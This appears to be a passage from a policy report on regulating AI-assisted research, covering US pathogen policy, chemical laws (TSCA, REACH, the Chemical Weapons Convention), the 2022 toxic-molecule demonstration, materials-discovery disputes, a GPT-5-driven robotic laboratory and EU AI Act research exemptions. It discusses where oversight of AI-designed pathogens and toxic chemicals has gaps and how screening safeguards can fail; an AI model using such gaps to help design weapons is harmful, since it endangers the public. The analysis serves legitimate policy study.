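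In Britain, the rules bind private companies as well as universities because the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 are law rather than conditions of funding. Anyone who plans to modify a microorganism in a laboratory must first assess the risk, and the more dangerous classes of work need consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before they start. But the regulations cover modifying, growing, storing or otherwise using an organism, so they do not apply to a team that only designs a genome. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes the same pattern in the United States and other countries, where policies have concentrated on laboratories that handle biological materials. Replacing funding conditions with law would extend the rules to private laboratories but not,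 by itself, to computer-only research.

### Too vague, too strict or too lax

Scientists' complaints about the July policy have mostly concerned its wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, said that its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). But Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than earlier guidance, though he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the reviews.

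The policy is less clear partly because it no longer uses a list. A laboratory can check its work against a list, but a list misses anything new, including a pathogen that an AI model has designed. A test based on consequences can cover the new pathogen, but only if someone predicts the consequences correctly before the experiment. The policy is also unclear because a footnote tells readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but does not explain how a benefit could count in favour of work that the main text prohibits.

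Others think the policy is too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research of all kinds. The American Society for Microbiology called the categories broad and said that ending such research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather fund safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2025 pause gives these critics some support. Agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. The July policy largely keeps the wording of the executive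 order behind the pause, so the new review body will not necessarily release these projects, and it cannot release any until it is operating.

The criticism that the policy is too lax is stronger for computational and private research than for federally funded experiments. The policy also leaves the first judgement of risk to the applicant, who wants the grant and may not see the danger. Audits and the threat of financial penalties should discourage dishonest answers but will do less to prevent honest mistakes, especially under definitions that specialists find vague.

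### The case for leaving designs alone

The best defence of excluding computer-only research predates the policy. At the National Academies workshop in April 2025, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology, who had co-chaired a study of AI in the life sciences, argued that a design is only a hypothesis. Researchers generate many designs on a computer, filter them and test a few, and in Stuart's view a design becomes a concern as a biological agent only once someone has made it. AI tools were very good at designing molecules, where the task is simple and data are plentiful, but they could not design something as complicated as a highly transmissible virus because the necessary data did not exist. The same tools were speeding up work on vaccines and antibodies, and reviewing every design would delay that work.

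Gronvall added that restrictions on influenza research had left scientists knowing too little about the H5N1 strain then circulating in birds and cows. She also considered it nearly impossible to predict how a design would perform in the laboratory. This is a serious practical objection to reviewing designs at all, because a reviewer who cannot tell a dangerous design from a useless one will either approve nearly everything or delay a lot of harmless work.

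Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also at the workshop, was less comfortable. She warned that powerful threats might come "from code" rather than from nature, and that the tools were advancing faster than the norms for sharing them. Stuart, too, thought that AI design needed close monitoring. She favoured an "if-then" approach to publication, in which the decision would depend on a design's purpose and on how easily and accurately someone could make it.

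Five months later, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) showed in the laboratory how short the step from design to organism can be. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, they used AI to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. As precautions, they used models whose developers had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data, and they worked with harmless bacterial strains and a type of phage that infects only bacteria.

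The result partly supports both sides. About 19 in 20 designs failed, and the team needed a laboratory to find out which ones worked, much as Stuart had said. A phage of this kind also has a tiny, well-studied genome, so success with it is weak evidence about viruses that infect people. But a few hundred attempts were enough for a single project to turn computer designs into 16 functioning viruses. If the success rate rises, or if designs for more complex viruses begin to work, a published design will be closer to usable instructions than to a hypothesis, and the argument for waiting until someone makes the virus will weaken.

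Under the July 2026 policy, the laboratory half of a federally funded project like this one would arguably involve a biological agent, because a phage kills bacteria and the policy's definition includes microorganisms that can kill any "living organism". The policy would still not prohibit that half, because nobody expects a harmless phage to damage society. It would not prohibit the design half whatever the virus. Nor would it have required anyone to leave human viruses out of the training data, because building a model is purely computational research.

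## Chemistry: rules set by quantity, listed substances and sale

The US policy on risky biology is a condition of federal money, but laws on chemicals generally bind anyone who makes, imports or sells them. These laws apply only once a substance exists, and chemists who use AI to look for new molecules do much of their work before then. They use AI because there are far too many possible molecules to test. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a few hundred molecular building blocks can give tens of thousands of different results with one type of reaction, and about 10²² with five. A model can search part of that range and suggest a few candidates worth making.

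Chemical rules begin at different points. The main US law on new industrial chemicals starts with manufacture, and its EU counterpart adds duties as the tonnage rises. The treaty against chemical weapons bans making or using any chemical as a weapon, but its inspections are based on listed chemicals, quantities and facilities.

### New substances in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial distribution. Other laws cover drugs and pesticides. A chemist who has only designed a molecule on a computer has not manufactured anything, so the Act does not apply. The Act applies once the chemist makes a sample, but a research exemption usually removes the duty to notify.

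The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) sets out the conditions for the exemption. The company may make the substance only in small quantities and solely for research and development. "Small" means no more than the research needs, and there is no fixed weight or time limit. A technically qualified person must use the substance or directly supervise its use. The company must also warn its own researchers, and anyone it supplies directly, of any health risk it has reason to suspect.

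To find out whether there is such a risk, the company reviews what it already has: reports of bad reactions in people exposed to the substance, warnings from suppliers, data on health and environmental effects, and information that came with any relevant EPA rule or order. It doesn't have to run new tests. It can skip this review if the work stays in laboratories that follow prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity and samples go only to other such laboratories.

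The exemption dates from 1986 and does not mention computer predictions. A company could now have a model's prediction that a molecule is poisonous before anyone has made it. If that prediction counts as data on health effects, the company would have to consider it once it made a sample, unless the laboratory exception applied. The resulting warning would go to the people handling the sample, and the exemption does not require the company to send it to EPA.

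Companies claim the exemption without applying for it. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, a company that does so is solely responsible for proving that it qualifies. The company may charge other researchers for the substance but may not distribute it to consumers. The exemption generally ends if any of the substance goes to a commercial use other than research. Until then, EPA often will not know that the substance exists.

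Even fewer requirements apply to some research. The notification rules do not cover non-commercial work by universities, government laboratories and independent non-profit institutes, unless the work is meant to lead to something commercial. The exemption's conditions also do not apply to a company that makes a small amount of a substance only to test whether it works as a pesticide.

Stix and colleagues count the rules on new chemicals among the closest precedents for governing AI systems that companies use only internally, because in both cases harm could spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. The research exemption is a modest precedent because it requires warnings and competent supervision inside the company but gives the government no regular way to learn what the company has made.

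Congress has been considering changes to the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) describes a committee draft from February that would substantially alter how EPA decides whether a company can make or import a new chemical. A House committee held a hearing on a broader draft in January, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, a law-firm alert. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, warning of harm to children. The debate is about chemicals that companies want to manufacture, a much later stage than designing them on a computer.

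### European duties by the tonne

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). A company must register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne or more in a year, and it must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Below one tonne it does not have to register the substance, whatever its use.

Tonnage is a reasonable guide to pollution and workplace risks, since larger quantities of a chemical usually expose more people. Fully safety-testing every laboratory sample would also cost a great deal and protect few people. But tonnage is a poor guide to the danger of deliberate misuse, because a small amount of a very toxic substance can do more harm than a large amount of a mild one.

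REACH also distinguishes two kinds of research. *Article 3 Definitions* (2016) defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, in a volume of less than one tonne a year. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) describes "controlled conditions" as measures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as restricting access to qualified staff and collecting the waste. The one-tonne limit applies to the whole company or institution, not to each laboratory. Scientists doing this research may use substances that the EU otherwise restricts or allows only with authorisation.

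Product and process orientated research and development comes later. It covers trials in a pilot plant or on a production line, where a company works out how to manufacture a substance or tests its possible uses. These trials can use any quantity. At a tonne or more a year, the company can avoid registration for five years if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency and keeps to a list of named customers. The agency can ask for more information, impose conditions and extend the exemption.

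Suppose a company uses AI to design a new industrial solvent. While the solvent exists only as a structure in a file, REACH does not apply. The company then makes 50 grams and tests it in its own laboratory, which is scientific research and requires no registration. A year later it makes three tonnes in a pilot plant. It must then either register the solvent or notify the agency that it is doing product-oriented research, and this may be the first time any authority hears of the solvent.

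An authority could learn of the solvent earlier if the company shared a sample. When a company or university supplies a sample to another organisation, this legally counts as placing it on the market, however small the amount. The supplier must classify the substance. If it is hazardous, the supplier must also label and package it accordingly, provide a safety data sheet and report the classification to the agency's inventory. These duties protect the people who receive the sample. Emailing the molecule's structure would trigger none of them, although the recipient might be able to make the molecule.

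The Commission decided in April 2026 not to propose a full revision of REACH, after its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. It plans instead to simplify the law by changing its annexes. These changes could still increase the data that companies must supply at low tonnages, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). That increase would affect companies that already have to register.

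### A treaty that bans a purpose and inspects facilities

While TSCA and REACH deal with accidental harm, such as pollution and workplace poisoning, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with deliberate harm. Its member states promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon under the treaty unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

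Because of the criterion, the ban covers unlisted chemicals, including those that nobody had imagined when governments negotiated the treaty and any that an AI model proposes in the future. Member states must also prohibit people and companies in their territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do.

The word "develop" extends the ban to work done long before production. A government that designed toxic molecules on a computer for a weapons programme would arguably be developing chemical weapons before it had made any. If nobody could breach the ban on development until a finished substance existed, that ban would add little to the ban on production, though one could object that the definition refers to chemicals and a design is not yet a chemical. A drug company that runs similar software to screen out poisonous candidates does not breach the ban, because its purpose is different.

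Inspectors have much less information at that stage. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance mainly through declarations. Member states report facilities and activities involving chemicals on three lists, called schedules, as well as plants that make large amounts of certain other organic chemicals. The reporting threshold depends on the chemical, and inspectors visit many of the declared sites. A software company that handles no chemicals has nothing to declare. Another member state could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but would first need grounds for suspicion.

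An expert group acknowledges in a report on AI (OPCW, 2026) that the existing schedules may not explicitly cover future threats. This is a weakness in detection, since the general purpose criterion already makes it illegal to develop an unlisted chemical as a weapon. Adding chemicals to the schedules would help inspectors find some violations at factories, but it would not let them see work done on a computer. Even if they could see that work, they would have to judge its purpose, and a list of molecules with predicted toxicities looks much the same whether its owner wants to avoid the molecules or make them.

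### The 2022 demonstration

The best-known evidence that AI could help with such designs comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used a generative model to look for medicines. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the model could also be used to generate toxic molecules. According to the OPCW's summary, it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known chemical warfare agents.

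A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The company's researchers had not thought about how someone could misuse their software, and published the result to warn others in the field who might not have done so either. They recommended better ethics training for science students, a code of conduct for companies, a way to report suspected misuse to the authorities, and controls on access to models.

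Nobody synthesised any of the molecules, so their toxicities are predictions, some of which may be wrong. The experiment provides no evidence that anyone could make the molecules or use them as weapons. It did show that a tool built to find medicines could also be used to look for poisons, and there is no sign that the company needed special resources to do this.

The work triggered no review under chemical law, because there was no substance to notify, register or declare. It also didn't breach the Convention, because the researchers' purpose was to understand a threat. If they had not published, a regulator would have had no obvious way to find out.

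### From one model to a market of tools

Chemists have since gained many more AI tools to choose from. Some general-purpose models can now control laboratory equipment as well as suggest experiments. In September 2025, Alampara and colleagues judged that many uses of these models in chemistry were still prototypes, but expected many to mature in the coming years. Six months later, the OPCW report described agents that already coordinated several stages of design, evaluation and optimisation and could pursue a broad goal for long periods with little guidance.

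A second change is the use of AI for synthesis planning, which is working out how to make a molecule. The tools work backwards from a target to simpler starting materials, or forwards from materials to a product. Drug and chemical companies use them to save time. Some vendors sell them as part of a company's internal software, while others offer them online with little or no check on the user. People can also run open-source versions on their own computers.

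The OPCW's scientific advisers first noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, but most of the organisation's work on AI is recent. It met outside experts in April 2024 and held a conference in Morocco that October with 190 participants from 46 member states. It then appointed a group of 15 specialists, who worked through 2025 and produced a 120-page report with 16 recommendations.

Several recommendations would help the OPCW do its existing job. Software could turn decades of declarations into searchable data and flag inconsistencies for a human expert to check, and AI could help the OPCW anticipate chemicals that the schedules do not cover. Other recommendations apply earlier, when someone is planning a synthesis. The OPCW would keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI for this purpose, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification, and would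 try to persuade the companies to adopt safeguards. It would also work with member states on a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries.

These upstream measures depend on cooperation. According to the report, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Presenting the findings in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group's vice-chair and the secretary of the OPCW's scientific board said that the group had assessed the science and that political considerations were for the Director-General and the member states (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026). Unusual queries would show up in a vendor's records, where neither inspectors nor national authorities would normally see them. The Convention places its obligations on states, so a government that wanted vendors to keep such records and report what they found would probably need a domestic law.

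### Singling out a few chemical models

Most chemical models do not need this kind of oversight. Drug companies predict toxicity to avoid it, and a rule for every model that can predict toxicity would cover much of ordinary drug discovery and chemical safety work. Proposals for oversight therefore try to identify the few models that could contribute to a very serious attack.

The OPCW report borrows its approach from biology. In 2025, Pannu and colleagues proposed that developers of biological models run "red-flag" tests for specific dangerous abilities and add technical safeguards to models that have them. The OPCW's experts think similar measures may suit AI for planning chemical synthesis. Developers would test models before deployment for abilities that could help with high-consequence misuse. Vendors would verify a user's identity, and where appropriate the user's affiliation and purpose,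 before giving access to advanced functions. Software would screen requests and block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.

Each measure has a practical limit. Software can compare a request with a list of prohibited chemicals fairly easily, but to recognise an unlisted hazard it must predict toxicity, and it will sometimes block a legitimate chemist or miss a real danger. Identity checks work only while the vendor runs the model on its own computers. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer choose who uses it, so the test before release matters most for open-source tools. Under the proposal, developers would run these tests themselves, so the potential for misuse could still go unnoticed.

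The narrow approach also requires deciding where to draw the line. In medicine, the FDA can reject a drug because its risks outweigh its benefits for patients. A synthesis planner has no comparable patient group, and the ability that makes it useful to a manufacturer may be the one that causes concern. The experts mainly recommended monitoring and persuasion, and did not settle on a threshold. This is a sensible start, since nobody can draw a good line without knowing which tools exist and what they can do, but it leaves the decision to the companies for now.

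### Is making the chemical the hard part?

The main objection to any oversight of chemical design is that the hard part is making, handling and delivering a toxic substance without being injured or caught, not designing it. Highly toxic chemicals have been known for more than a century, so a person who wants one does not need AI to invent another. On this view, governments should keep focusing on materials, equipment and factories, where the Convention's inspectors already work.

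The OPCW report supports much of this. It says that illicit synthesis has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, the practical skill chemists gain from solving problems, improving a process and scaling it up. It also requires precursors, specialised equipment and suppliers. Alampara and colleagues explain why that skill may be hard to get from a model. Chemists often cannot put it into words, and results can depend on conditions that papers rarely record, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory. The available data are also uneven. In ChemPile, a large open collection of chemistry text, one dataset for predicting reactions has more than five billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. Another, for predicting how much product a recipe yields, has 8,372. Two datasets cannot show everything a model has learned, but these are consistent with the view that the practical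 side of chemistry is harder to learn from text.

The objection is convincing when it concerns only a design. A list of molecules that software predicts to be toxic is of little use to someone who cannot make them, and requiring every such list to be submitted for review would create a lot of paperwork while doing little to improve safety.

The case for scrutinising synthesis planners, and agents that use them, is stronger than the case for scrutinising models that only predict properties, because planners help with part of the making. The OPCW's experts conclude that these tools can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the search for a workable route. The user must still do the practical work, and it is uncertain how much a plan helps someone with little laboratory experience. Experienced chemists need less help but may gain more from it, because they can recognise and correct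 a bad plan.

The objection also assumes that the person who wants the chemical has to make it. Some laboratories now run experiments for distant customers, who submit instructions through a website and never buy the materials or touch the equipment. The OPCW report warns that when such services are combined with AI planning tools, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture". The laboratory would then be the place to check who the customer is and what the experiment is for.

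## Materials research and automated laboratories

Many new materials are new chemical substances, so chemical registration laws apply once someone makes or imports enough of them. Beyond that, no authority approves a new alloy, ceramic or semiconductor the way the FDA approves a medicine. The same ceramic might end up in a floor tile, a jet engine or an artificial hip, and its safety depends on how it is used. Regulators therefore mostly judge materials as parts of finished products, long after the stage when researchers use AI to find them.

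### Certification and export controls

Aircraft makers face some of the strictest rules. For large airliners, US regulations require the manufacturer to show from experience or tests that a material is suitable and durable, and to derive its design strength statistically. If the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the material is stronger than the design value. That requires many samples from a settled production process, which doesn't exist when someone first proposes the material.

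American building codes are more flexible and generally let a local official accept an unlisted material if the applicant shows that it performs as well as a listed one. The FDA evaluates a finished medical device, including how the body reacts to it, and does not approve its materials separately. *AIMBio-Mat* (Mei, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a design for an AI platform for biomedical materials, proposes controls that become stricter in a similar way. If researchers only ranked candidates for laboratory testing, the controls would all be internal: good records, an estimate of the model's uncertainty and a person's approval before experiments. To use the results as evidence for a regulated device, they would also need independent validation and control over changes to the model.

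Export controls can apply much sooner because they cover information as well as goods. The US control list includes materials that exceed set performance levels, such as carbon fibres above a certain stiffness and strength for their weight, and much of the technical knowledge needed to make them. A company might therefore need a licence to email a secret recipe abroad or share it with a foreign colleague. The rules exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A university can therefore publish a similar recipe from such research without a licence, but the exclusion doesn't cover physical samples. Performance levels are hard to apply to a predicted material because nobody has measured its performance yet.

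### Predicted materials and real ones

In 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions from an AI system called GNoME. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reports that GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable relative to those in the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. Of these, 381,000 lay on the updated "convex hull", meaning that no mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy, so in theory they won't break down into such a mixture. The hull changes whenever someone adds a more stable compound, and GNoME's predictions displaced at least 5,000 materials that earlier databases had listed as stable.

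These calculations usually assume that every element has its own place in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, which crystallographers call compositional disorder. Chemists may have known the disordered version of a "new" compound for decades.

This problem was central to the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from X-ray diffraction patterns and adjusted the recipe after a failure. In 2023, its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds.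 The critics were still impressed that robots could run the whole cycle.

The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four whose diffraction patterns were inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that this total still counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

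Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures with requested properties, had a similar problem. In January 2025, its developers announced that they had made one of the materials it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the product was essentially a compound first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data. The only other known compounds Juelsholt found among the model's public predictions were some iron-based oxides. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) found that many of its successfully synthesized materials were already known, although the Materials Project had marked them as purely theoretical.

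Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a stricter test in November 2026. They chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting its ingredients in an electric arc. Three formed a predicted structure and were clearly new. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten came out as disordered versions, and eleven separated into other substances. Three more formed compounds that earlier papers had described, which the team discovered only when it searched the literature again. Arc melting is quick and cheap, and a slower method might have succeeded with some of the compounds that failed. Success also depends heavily on the choice of chemistry. An earlier group that kept to one well-understood family made 15 of its 16 targets, while another group, working with sulfides and selenides, made none of its 15.

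AI has helped less with making materials than with proposing them. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports laboratory tests of recipes by people and by language models. For known materials, the first-round success rates were 83% for people and 75% for the models. For unknown materials, the rates were 17% for people and 22% for the models in the first round, and 22% and 14% in the second. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes the field's bottleneck as synthesizing compounds rather than proposing them.

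The computer work is still getting faster. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected a commercial coding assistant to their database of about 15 million calculations, along with prediction models and a map of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked in plain words for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell. The agent rejected its first choice because the synthesis released too little energy, then settled on a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, all within 4 minutes and 20 seconds. A later calculation agreed with its estimate of which light the compound would absorb. When the same agent had only web search, it proposed materials already discussed in the literature. But the reaction map by itself is a poor guide to practical chemistry. Ranking routes by the energy released did worse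 than chance at recovering the ingredients that chemists had chosen.

### How dangerous is a new material likely to be?

The public record shows little catastrophic risk from AI-designed materials. None of these studies describes a material that could cause mass harm, and no AI-designed material is publicly known to have done so. A crystal doesn't reproduce or spread from person to person. Better materials can help a state build missiles, nuclear equipment or military aircraft, which is why export controls exist, but the state also needs factories and years of engineering, which gives other governments time to respond. Explosives and highly toxic compounds are a more direct danger, but they belong with the chemical risks. The evidence for this judgement is limited, because researchers have studied misuse far less in materials than in biology. Even so, a security review of every predicted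 crystal structure would be hard to justify, since most of them may never exist.

Toxicity and persistence are more realistic concerns. A nanoparticle's effect on cells can depend on its size and surface as well as its composition, and Mei and colleagues note that its measured size or charge may differ from one laboratory's test to another's. Designers can easily overlook persistence because they often want durability. Manufacturers sold fluorinated "forever chemicals" for decades before governments restricted them, and a model that searches only for durable coatings could lead chemists back to similar substances. Registration would catch some of these problems, but only after a company had invested in production.

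Poor reproducibility mainly wastes researchers' time, but the errors can spread. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project, a database developers use to train models, wrongly listed a tantalum-chromium oxide as experimentally verified. Better records and independent measurements would help more than a new regulator.

### What GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory did

Robots that run experiments raise harder questions, because the same equipment and planning software can serve biology and chemistry as well as materials research. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-driving laboratories, in which each result informs the AI's next choice of experiment, from older automation, in which a robot followed a person's script or software suggested experiments for a person to run. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*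 (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a small project that needed only 18 experiments to find that good films of a battery material grew between 650 and 690 °C.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger project in February 2026. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of making protein with an extract of bacterial cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their concentrations. Robots mixed tiny samples, kept them warm and measured how much green fluorescent protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

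The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, 29,527 of them in the six main rounds. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe at $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

People still chose the problem, the goal and the limits of the search, as Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty explained to Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the machines' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and fixed solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so GPT-5's share of the gain is unknown. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind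 the earlier record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of the recipe's main savings, a cheaper form of the building blocks of RNA, before it saw the paper.

The result is also narrow. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six were produced in amounts visible in a standard laboratory test. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the gains still have to be shown in other proteins and systems, and that the work needed experienced operators.

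Software checked each design's plate layout, controls, available ingredients and volumes, among other things, before the robots ran it. Only 2 of 480 plates in the main rounds turned out to have fundamental flaws. As the researchers describe it, the software checked for experiments that would fail, not for experiments that could be misused, which was reasonable for a harmless fluorescent protein and a fixed list of ingredients. OpenAI says it assesses the biosecurity implications under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy.

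### Which rules apply to an automated laboratory

None of the rules discussed so far applies just because AI chose the experiment. A biosafety committee considers the organisms, the genetic material and the containment, whether a scientist or a model designed the work. Such a committee would probably have had few concerns about the Ginkgo project. If an automated laboratory worked with something more dangerous, the select agent rules and the conditions of any federal funding would apply as usual.

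Some of these duties depend on a scientist watching the work. In a laboratory that runs overnight, the software may design and start the next batch before anyone reads a result that should have stopped a federally funded project under the July 2026 biology policy. The US research exemption for new chemicals can also require direct supervision, but it is unclear what counts as direct supervision when a language model directs the robot.

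Workplace safety law also applies to automated laboratories, but its purpose is to protect employees. US laboratories that use hazardous chemicals must have a written safety plan that states which procedures need the employer's prior approval. This requirement could make a company decide in advance which experiments an AI system may start by itself. However, the company itself would give the approval, and an inspector would check whether the work could hurt someone in the room. Automation may reduce that risk by keeping people out of the room, without making the product of the experiment any safer.

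A remote laboratory has the instructions, the materials and the results, but no general US law appears to require it to find out who its customers are or why they want an experiment. Export controls and sanctions forbid some dealings, and the laboratory may have to meet screening rules when it orders DNA. Otherwise, companies mostly decide for themselves how to check customers. Ginkgo knew its partner and wrote the machine instructions itself, so this project provides little evidence of how well a laboratory would screen strangers who submit their own.

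### Reviewing a project that keeps changing

In most reviews of research, a scientist describes the planned experiments in a proposal and a committee considers their risks. Such a description is hard to write for a self-driving laboratory. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the field, describes a planned system called Genesis that would study yeast in 1,000 miniature bioreactors, using about 20,000 yeast strains and drugs from a collection of roughly 10,000 compounds. That allows about 200 million strain-drug pairs, and nobody could list in advance which ones the software will choose. The Congressional Research Service also notes suggestions that "AI scientists" could generate ideas and experiments beyond the tasks people set them.

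Automated experiments can also move faster than review. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory tested more than 15,000 mixtures in their last three rounds, which took about two months. The US review body for risky biology has 90 days to make a single recommendation. If such a project ever needed a separate review for each round, most of its time would go to waiting for reviews.

Reviewers could instead approve a project's limits, meaning which organisms, genes and ingredients the software may use and which results must stop the work. The Ginkgo project already had such limits, enforced by the software that checked each design. A committee could have examined them once without reading 29,527 recipes, and that would probably be enough for work with yeast or fluorescent protein.

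But the limits also changed during the project. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, and the team bought those it could find commercially and added them to the permitted list. Later, the team gave the model access to the internet and a computer. These changes were harmless here, but each made the original description of the project less accurate. For more dangerous work, a reviewer would need to know about such changes before the next batch ran, so annual checks would be too infrequent.

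## AI law: research exemptions and the definition of general-purpose models

Rules for products and laboratories rarely give anyone reason to examine the AI model behind an idea. A law on AI could require this earlier, because it can regulate the model itself rather than what people make with it. The EU's AI Act is the broadest such law, and California and New York have passed narrower ones. These laws cover the largest general-purpose models but mostly miss specialised biological ones. The definition of a general-purpose model explains this gap more than the research exemptions do.

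### Two exemptions for research

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act does not apply to a system or model that someone has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and put into service with that as its "sole purpose". The exemption also covers what the system or model produces. It concerns AI as a research tool, such as a protein model that biologists use to study enzymes. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, such as a company's work on a chatbot it is still training.

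Recital 25, which the website AI Act Explorer reproduces, explains that both clauses are meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties. Any AI system that the clauses don't cover remains subject to the Act even when people use it for research, so a laboratory can't exempt an ordinary commercial product by using it for science.

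In the commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo interprets "sole purpose" strictly to mean that the developer must have made the AI for science and its users must use it for nothing else. It is harder to say which research is scientific, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws an analogy to REACH, the EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. By that analogy, training a small model to study how AI systems fail would be scientific research, while improving the next commercial model would not.

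The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes applied and privately funded work. A drug company's search for new molecules might be product-oriented under the chemicals law but scientific under the data protection law.

The two exemptions end at different points. Article 2(8) stops applying when the developer places the AI on the market or puts it into service, which can include starting to use it in-house. It also doesn't cover tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions, for which the Act has separate rules. Article 2(6) can exempt a model for its whole life if science remains its sole purpose.

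### Three cases

If a university trains a protein model and uses it only in its own laboratory, Article 2(8) exempts the training and Article 2(6) exempts the model once biologists start to use it. It is less clear whether these exemptions apply if a drug company joins the project to look for products. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that public grants may require researchers to work with industry, so a university may not be able to avoid this uncertainty.

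Now suppose the university publishes the model for anyone to download. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that Article 2(6) protects putting a model into service but might not protect publishing it. Even a free download could count as placing the model on the market, because the Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity" with or without payment.

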